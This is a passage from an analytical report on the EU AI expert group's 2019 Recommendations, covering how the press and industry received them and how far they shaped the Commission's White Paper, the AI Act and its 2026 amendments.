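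Redress is difficult because a rejected applicant has to know that software scored her before she can challenge the result, and the employer may have filled the job by the time a person reviews her case. She would need a fast review or compensation. If the fault affected everyone with a career gap, the software company should also alert its customers, because most of those applicants will never complain.

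Some of the group's other proposals would also affect the product. If the software judged enthusiasm from facial expressions, the company would have to justify this use of biometrics, which would be hard to do for a job where customers never see the employee's face. If a chatbot held the first interview, employers would have to tell applicants that it was not a person.

All this could be a heavy burden for a firm with a dozen employees. A sandbox would help by giving the firm a regulator's advice during development, while the software is still cheap to change.

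### How the press, the industry and members responded

Journalists mostly led with the prohibitions. Before the launch, Agence Europe's *Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence takes a position on sensitive issues* opened with the experts' opposition to mass surveillance, lethal weapons and the rating of citizens. Its second article, *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence*, covered risk-based governance and the mapping of EU laws, which would affect far more companies but are less newsworthy. ALLAI's selection had the same emphasis, so it was not limited to the press. Access Now also welcomed these proposals, despite its wider criticism of the report.

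DIGITALEUROPE emphasised different recommendations. Its director, Bonefeld-Dahl, shared responsibility for drafting the chapter on governance and regulation as its co-rapporteur. In its statement on the launch, the association highlighted sandboxes and a principle-based approach that is proportionate to risk and builds on existing law, but it mentioned none of the bans. It fully supported "the overall approach" but said that it "would disagree with some of the recommendations", without naming them. That is understandable in a group that worked by consensus, but readers could not tell which limits the industry would later resist.

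techUK was more direct. It accused the group of contradicting itself by warning against "unnecessarily prescriptive regulation" and then calling for new regulation. This is not really a contradiction. A binding law can set out principles and leave companies to decide how to meet them, as data protection law often does. techUK had a better point about timing. Organisations had only just begun to try out the checklist in the Ethics Guidelines, and it made sense to see whether the questions worked before forcing anyone to answer them. techUK also found many of the proposals so broad that people could interpret them in several ways. Boing Boing, which wanted stricter limits, had much the same complaint.

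Thomas Metzinger's view of the Recommendations is uncertain because he seems to have made no first-hand statement about them. Boing Boing reported that he and Fanny Hidvegi of Access Now had publicly condemned the report, but the remark it attributed to Metzinger, that red lines had shrunk to "critical concerns", appears to be about the Ethics Guidelines.

Metzinger criticised the Guidelines in an April 2019 opinion piece in the German newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, which Veale cites under its English title, "Ethics Washing Made in Europe". He called them "a compromise of which I am not proud", though still the best of their kind. Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group left out of the Guidelines, quotes his central accusation, that industry organises ethical debates "to buy time" and delay effective regulation. The Recommendations partly answer this accusation,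 because the group now asked for a ban and new rules, although a sceptic could reply that an invitation to "consider" regulation also buys time.

### Was existing law enough?

Most of the dispute over regulation was about whether existing law, properly applied, already protected people well enough. BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, thought in its *Artificial Intelligence recommendations* that Europe should first try applying existing law properly. It argued that AI is a collection of technologies that several areas of law already regulate, and that a single framework for such different uses could stifle useful ones.

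There was good evidence for this view. O'Sullivan's slides include a table, credited to the data policy think tank CIPL, that matches all seven requirements in the Ethics Guidelines with provisions of the GDPR. Human oversight, for example, corresponds to the right to have a person intervene in certain automated decisions. But some matches are weak. The table pairs societal and environmental wellbeing with rules on transparency and impact assessments for personal data, which would do little about a system's electricity consumption.

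techUK went further and said that companies could not legally deploy AI that adversely affected someone's human rights, so the mandatory assessment ignored existing law. The hiring example shows why this is too simple. EU law already prohibited sex discrimination in recruitment, but a rejected applicant cannot see how the software scored everyone else and may never suspect that she has a case. The GDPR requires an impact assessment for risky uses of personal data, but that duty falls mainly on the employer, who may know very little about how the software works. An assessment by the seller would find problems that the employer could not. Lawmakers could have closed that gap by amending the GDPR, though, so it does not prove that Europe needed a separate AI law.

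DIGITALEUROPE reported that participants in the group's sectoral workshops in 2020 also considered existing law a good framework when combined with the lessons of the Ethics Guidelines. However, the Guidelines were voluntary, so a careless company could ignore them.

The mapping exercise in Recommendation 27 was the obvious way to find out who was right, and both techUK and DIGITALEUROPE supported it. The group asked for a ban on mass-scale scoring before the results were in. This was reasonable, since a ban does little harm if the practice is already illegal and fills a serious gap if it is not. The case for waiting was stronger for the mandatory assessment, because companies would have to pay for it even where it repeated checks that the law already required.

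## How far the report shaped the White Paper and the AI Act

The Commission consulted the public on AI policy in a White Paper in February 2020 and proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, adopted the Act in 2024. It bans some uses of AI, sets requirements for high-risk systems and makes companies tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. The group had raised all three ideas in its June 2019 Recommendations.

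The Recommendations seem to have been one of several influences on EU AI law, and a smaller one than the Guidelines, even though the group had left regulation for this report. Vincent wrote at the time that the report was not a blueprint for legislation.

### Whom the Commission credited

The European Commission states on its page about the group that the group's recommendations "have served as resources" for several initiatives, including the White Paper and the updated Coordinated Plan. It gives the Guidelines a bigger role, saying that their seven requirements "are guiding the upcoming legislative steps in AI". In the first statement, "recommendations" probably means the group's advice in general, because the initiatives listed include a Commission communication from April 2019, when the Recommendations did not yet exist.

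The legislative documents also rely more on the Guidelines than on the Recommendations. The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) cites the Guidelines and the group's paper on the definition of AI, but not the Recommendations. The Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the proposed Act, names the Recommendations as one of the group's two reports, but traces the proposal to the Guidelines, the trial of their checklist and the public consultation. The proposal's explanatory memorandum derives the requirements for high-risk systems from the Guidelines. *Recital 27* of the final Act refers to the Guidelines and all seven of their requirements, but does not mention the Recommendations.

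Missing citations do not rule out influence, because officials can adopt an idea without citing it. The group also had personal links to the drafting. Andrea Renda, one of its academic members, was the lead author of a study that the Commission ordered for the impact assessment. Judging the influence of the Recommendations therefore requires comparing their proposals with those in the White Paper and the AI Act.

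### The White Paper's two halves

The first half of the White Paper concerns an "ecosystem of excellence" and proposes six actions, including research and testing centres, a partnership with industry and a programme to help public bodies buy AI. The second half, on an "ecosystem of trust", outlines a possible law. This division matches the group's two aims, but the Commission's 2018 strategy already contained both, so the match is poor evidence that the group influenced the White Paper.

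The legal reasoning is a closer match. The Commission reviewed existing law before considering new rules, as the group had asked. It found, for example, that general product-safety law did not cover services and focused on risks present when a product goes on sale, although later updates can change how software behaves. It concluded that a new law "may be needed". Feedback from the more than 350 organisations that took part in the checklist trial also showed that in many sectors the law did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight. This partly answered techUK's call to wait for the trial.

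The Commission also adopted a risk-based approach. An AI application would generally count as high-risk only if it met two conditions:

1. Companies or public bodies use it in a sector where significant risks are likely, such as healthcare, transport or energy. The law would list these sectors exhaustively.
2. They use it in a way that is likely to create significant risks.

Software that helps a surgeon decide where to cut would meet both conditions. A hospital's appointment system would meet only the first, since a fault in it would rarely do serious harm. The test misses harmful uses in unlisted sectors. If lawmakers left out housing, software that rejects rental applicants would face no new requirements, however much it affected them. The group had suggested assessing any system that could significantly affect people's lives, which would have included this software.

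The Commission saw the problem and proposed exceptions for recruitment software and remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance. These would always count as high-risk. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2020), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, still wanted a "more robust and nuanced" classification in its opinion on the White Paper. Lawmakers dropped the two-part test in the Act. A system is now high-risk either because it is part of a product that safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, or because its use is on a list that includes recruitment, exam scoring and credit scoring.

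### The proposals compared

| Subject | Expert group, 2019 | White Paper, 2020 | AI Act, as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Ban mass-scale scoring of individuals | No ban | Bans social scoring that leads to unjustified, disproportionate or out-of-context harm |
| Biometric identification | Refrain from "unjustified" uses | Always high-risk; a public debate on use in public places | Bans real-time identification by police in public places, with exceptions; other remote identification is high-risk |
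| Disclosure | Organisations must reveal that a system is non-human | People should know, unless it is obvious | Providers must design systems so that people know, unless it is obvious |
| Prior assessment and fundamental rights | Consider a mandatory assessment for systems with significant effects | Assessment of high-risk systems before sale | Assessment before sale; public bodies and some companies must also assess effects on fundamental rights before use |
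| Sandboxes | Set them up | No sandboxes, but centres for testing AI | At least one in every member state |
| Governance | Consider a new EU structure | Cooperation between national authorities, with possible help from an expert committee | An AI Office in the Commission, a board of member states and national authorities |

The disclosure rule changed least, although the Act moved the duty from the company that uses a chatbot to the company that makes it. If a bank uses a chatbot called "Anna", Anna's maker has to ensure that customers know Anna is software. Even this match is not clear evidence of the Recommendations' influence, because the Guidelines also called for people to know when they are dealing with AI.

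Regulatory sandboxes were in the group's report, missing from the White Paper and back in the 2021 proposal. The report may have influenced their return, but the Commission could also have taken the idea from elsewhere. Britain's financial regulator had run a sandbox since 2016, and the Council endorsed the idea in November 2020.

The Act is more specific on biometrics than the group was. A leaked draft of the White Paper contained a moratorium on facial recognition, which the Commission removed before publication. The EDPS still supported a moratorium on automated recognition in public spaces, covering other human features as well as faces. The Act's final ban is much narrower and leaves police some real-time uses, such as searching for a missing child, though these uses generally need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority.

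In 2021 the Commission proposed that most providers of listed high-risk systems carry out the prior assessment of compliance themselves. Liberties, a civil liberties organisation, called it unacceptable in its *Recommendations on the Commission's AI Regulation Proposal* to delegate this task to profit-oriented businesses, and asked for outside assessors in every case. Lawmakers kept self-assessment for most of the listed systems, but Parliament secured a separate assessment of fundamental rights, which some organisations using these systems must carry out. The result is closer to what the group had in mind than the Commission's proposal was.

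### The scoring ban, stage by stage

The ban on citizen scoring is the best evidence that the Recommendations influenced the AI Act, since it was the group's firmest request and became law. The group's Guidelines of April 2019 had listed citizen scoring only as a critical concern, but in June the Recommendations asked for a ban. The Commission left the ban out of the White Paper, although it warned that authorities could use AI for mass surveillance.

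In the same month as the White Paper, Access Now's *European Human Rights Agenda for the Digital Age Recommendations on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) called for a ban on "mass-scale citizen scoring", almost the same phrase the expert group had used. Access Now had a member in the expert group, so its campaigning could be one way the idea survived. Parliament took up the idea in January 2021, calling for a ban on highly intrusive social scoring by public authorities.

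The Commission's proposal of April 2021 banned social scoring only by public authorities and those acting on their behalf, so a company could still have scored people for its own purposes. Liberties asked lawmakers to extend the ban to private actors. Smuha, the expert group's former coordinator, and colleagues also called for stronger protection against scoring in *How the EU can achieve legally trustworthy AI* (2021).

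The Council and Parliament extended the ban on social scoring to companies during the negotiations. Others wanted it to cover more of the welfare state. Human Rights Watch's *EU Artificial Intelligence Regulation Should Ban Social Scoring* (2023) gave the example of an Austrian algorithm that affects which jobseekers get support, and argued that procedural safeguards could not fix such systems.

The final ban has applied since February 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, it covers public and private bodies but depends on how the person is affected. For example, a city would break the law if it rated residents on their library fines and social media posts, then moved those with low ratings down the waiting list for housing, because it would be punishing people in one part of life for their behaviour in another. A bank may still use someone's repayment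 history to decide on a loan, and an authority may use relevant data to look for benefit fraud, as long as they follow the other rules.

The ban therefore differs from the one the group requested. It has no mass-scale threshold, so it can apply to smaller schemes, but it allows scores that don't lead to harmful treatment. Much of what worried Human Rights Watch also remains possible.

Genicot (2025), in *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era*, writes that China's Social Credit System, announced in 2014, explicitly inspired the ban on social scoring. Genicot contrasts this foreign model with the scoring of Europeans for credit, productivity at work and suspected fraud, which lawmakers did not intend to ban. China may well have inspired the expert group too. If so, the group still recommended the ban nearly two years before the Commission proposed the Act, although the idea did not originate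 with the group. Genicot's study covers scoring and the Act, and does not measure the influence of the Recommendations.

### Other explanations for the Act

The decision to legislate probably owed more to Ursula von der Leyen than to the group's report. In July 2019, three weeks after the report was published, the incoming Commission president promised legislation on the human and ethical implications of AI within her first 100 days in office. Her promise explains why the White Paper came out so quickly, on day 80, although it was a consultation and not a law. The Commission also cited her programme when it argued for going beyond the non-binding Guidelines.

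The Act's levels of risk probably came from a German proposal. In October 2019 the German Data Ethics Commission, which advised the federal government, proposed five levels, from no regulation for harmless systems to a complete ban on the most dangerous. The European Commission described this scheme in the White Paper. The expert group had asked for a risk-based approach, but the German proposal is much closer to the Act's four levels, which also run from unrestricted use to prohibition.

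Most of the Act's procedures come from EU product-safety law, and someone familiar with that law could have designed much of the Act without reading the Recommendations. A manufacturer of lifts or medical devices already had to show that a product met legal requirements before selling it, often by following technical standards, and national authorities could take unsafe products off the market. The White Paper proposed using these existing procedures for AI wherever possible.

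The Commission also faced political pressure to legislate. In 2017, before the expert group existed, Parliament had asked for legislation where necessary. In October 2020 the European Council called for a clear definition of high-risk AI. More than 1,200 people and organisations responded to the White Paper, and the impact assessment cites their support for a legal framework. The Commission would probably have proposed a law even without the group's second report, because so many institutions wanted one.

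The evidence better supports the more modest reading of the report's influence. The Guidelines supplied most of the principles behind the requirements, and EU product law supplied the means of enforcing them. The Recommendations argued early for a scoring ban, mandatory assessment and new institutions, but others soon did the same. The ban might have arrived later or been weaker without the group, but nobody can show this from the published documents.

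### What the group missed and what lawmakers left out

The Act contains a chapter on general-purpose models, the large models behind systems such as ChatGPT. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce risks to society and report serious incidents. The group had not recommended these duties, and the Commission's 2021 proposal did not include them. The Council and Parliament added them during the negotiations, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025).

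General-purpose AI models are hard to fit into a law that classifies AI by use, because the same model can write a poem or rank job applicants. Lawmakers therefore based the extra duties on what a model can do. It is understandable that the group missed this problem in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT was released.

Some of the report's proposals did not enter the Act. The Commission excluded military AI from the White Paper, and the Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the group's requests on lethal weapons and security surveillance fell outside its scope. The Act also does not give children the clean slate at adulthood that the group proposed. The group did get its way in opposing legal personality for robots, which required no action from lawmakers.

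Compensation was the largest gap. In the 2021 impact assessment, the Commission promised separate rules on liability. It considered strict liability for some operators of AI, possibly with compulsory insurance, so that they would pay for damage even if they were not at fault. The AI Liability Directive it proposed in September 2022 was milder and would mainly have made it easier for victims to prove their case. Even so, the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement.

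Victims will get some help from the revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product. Member states must implement it by 9 December 2026. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data. A woman rejected by faulty hiring software has suffered none of these, so she would have to rely on discrimination law, where proving the case is hard, or on national liability rules.

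### What applies in December 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, amends the Act to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems. It cites late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities as the reasons. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards companies need.

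The timetable is now as follows:

- **In force:** the original eight bans, since February 2025; the duties for general-purpose models, since August 2025; and most of the remaining rules, including disclosure, since 2 August 2026.
- **New since 2 December 2026:** bans on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. Providers whose systems were on sale before August must also now mark AI-generated content.
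- **August 2027:** every member state should have a working sandbox.
- **December 2027:** requirements for the listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring.
- **August 2028:** requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products.

The law firm COBALT's guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, warns companies not to assume that the disclosure rules were postponed too. The bans were not postponed either. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists emotion recognition in workplaces among them, and the Commission's guidelines extend this ban to job applicants. So the hiring company in the earlier example could not legally judge a candidate's enthusiasm from her face today. But it will not have to meet the high-risk requirements for another year, and it may never have to meet them if its software is on sale before then and the design does not change significantly. Public authorities get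 no such permanent exemption, but they and their suppliers have until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

The amendments also weakened a duty related to the group's proposals on skills. Organisations that provide or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, but now they have to take measures to support that understanding. A company could probably meet this requirement with a short online course.

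Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that lawmakers postponed the requirements instead of fixing the Act. But the delay has real effects on rejected job applicants and others whom the requirements should protect.
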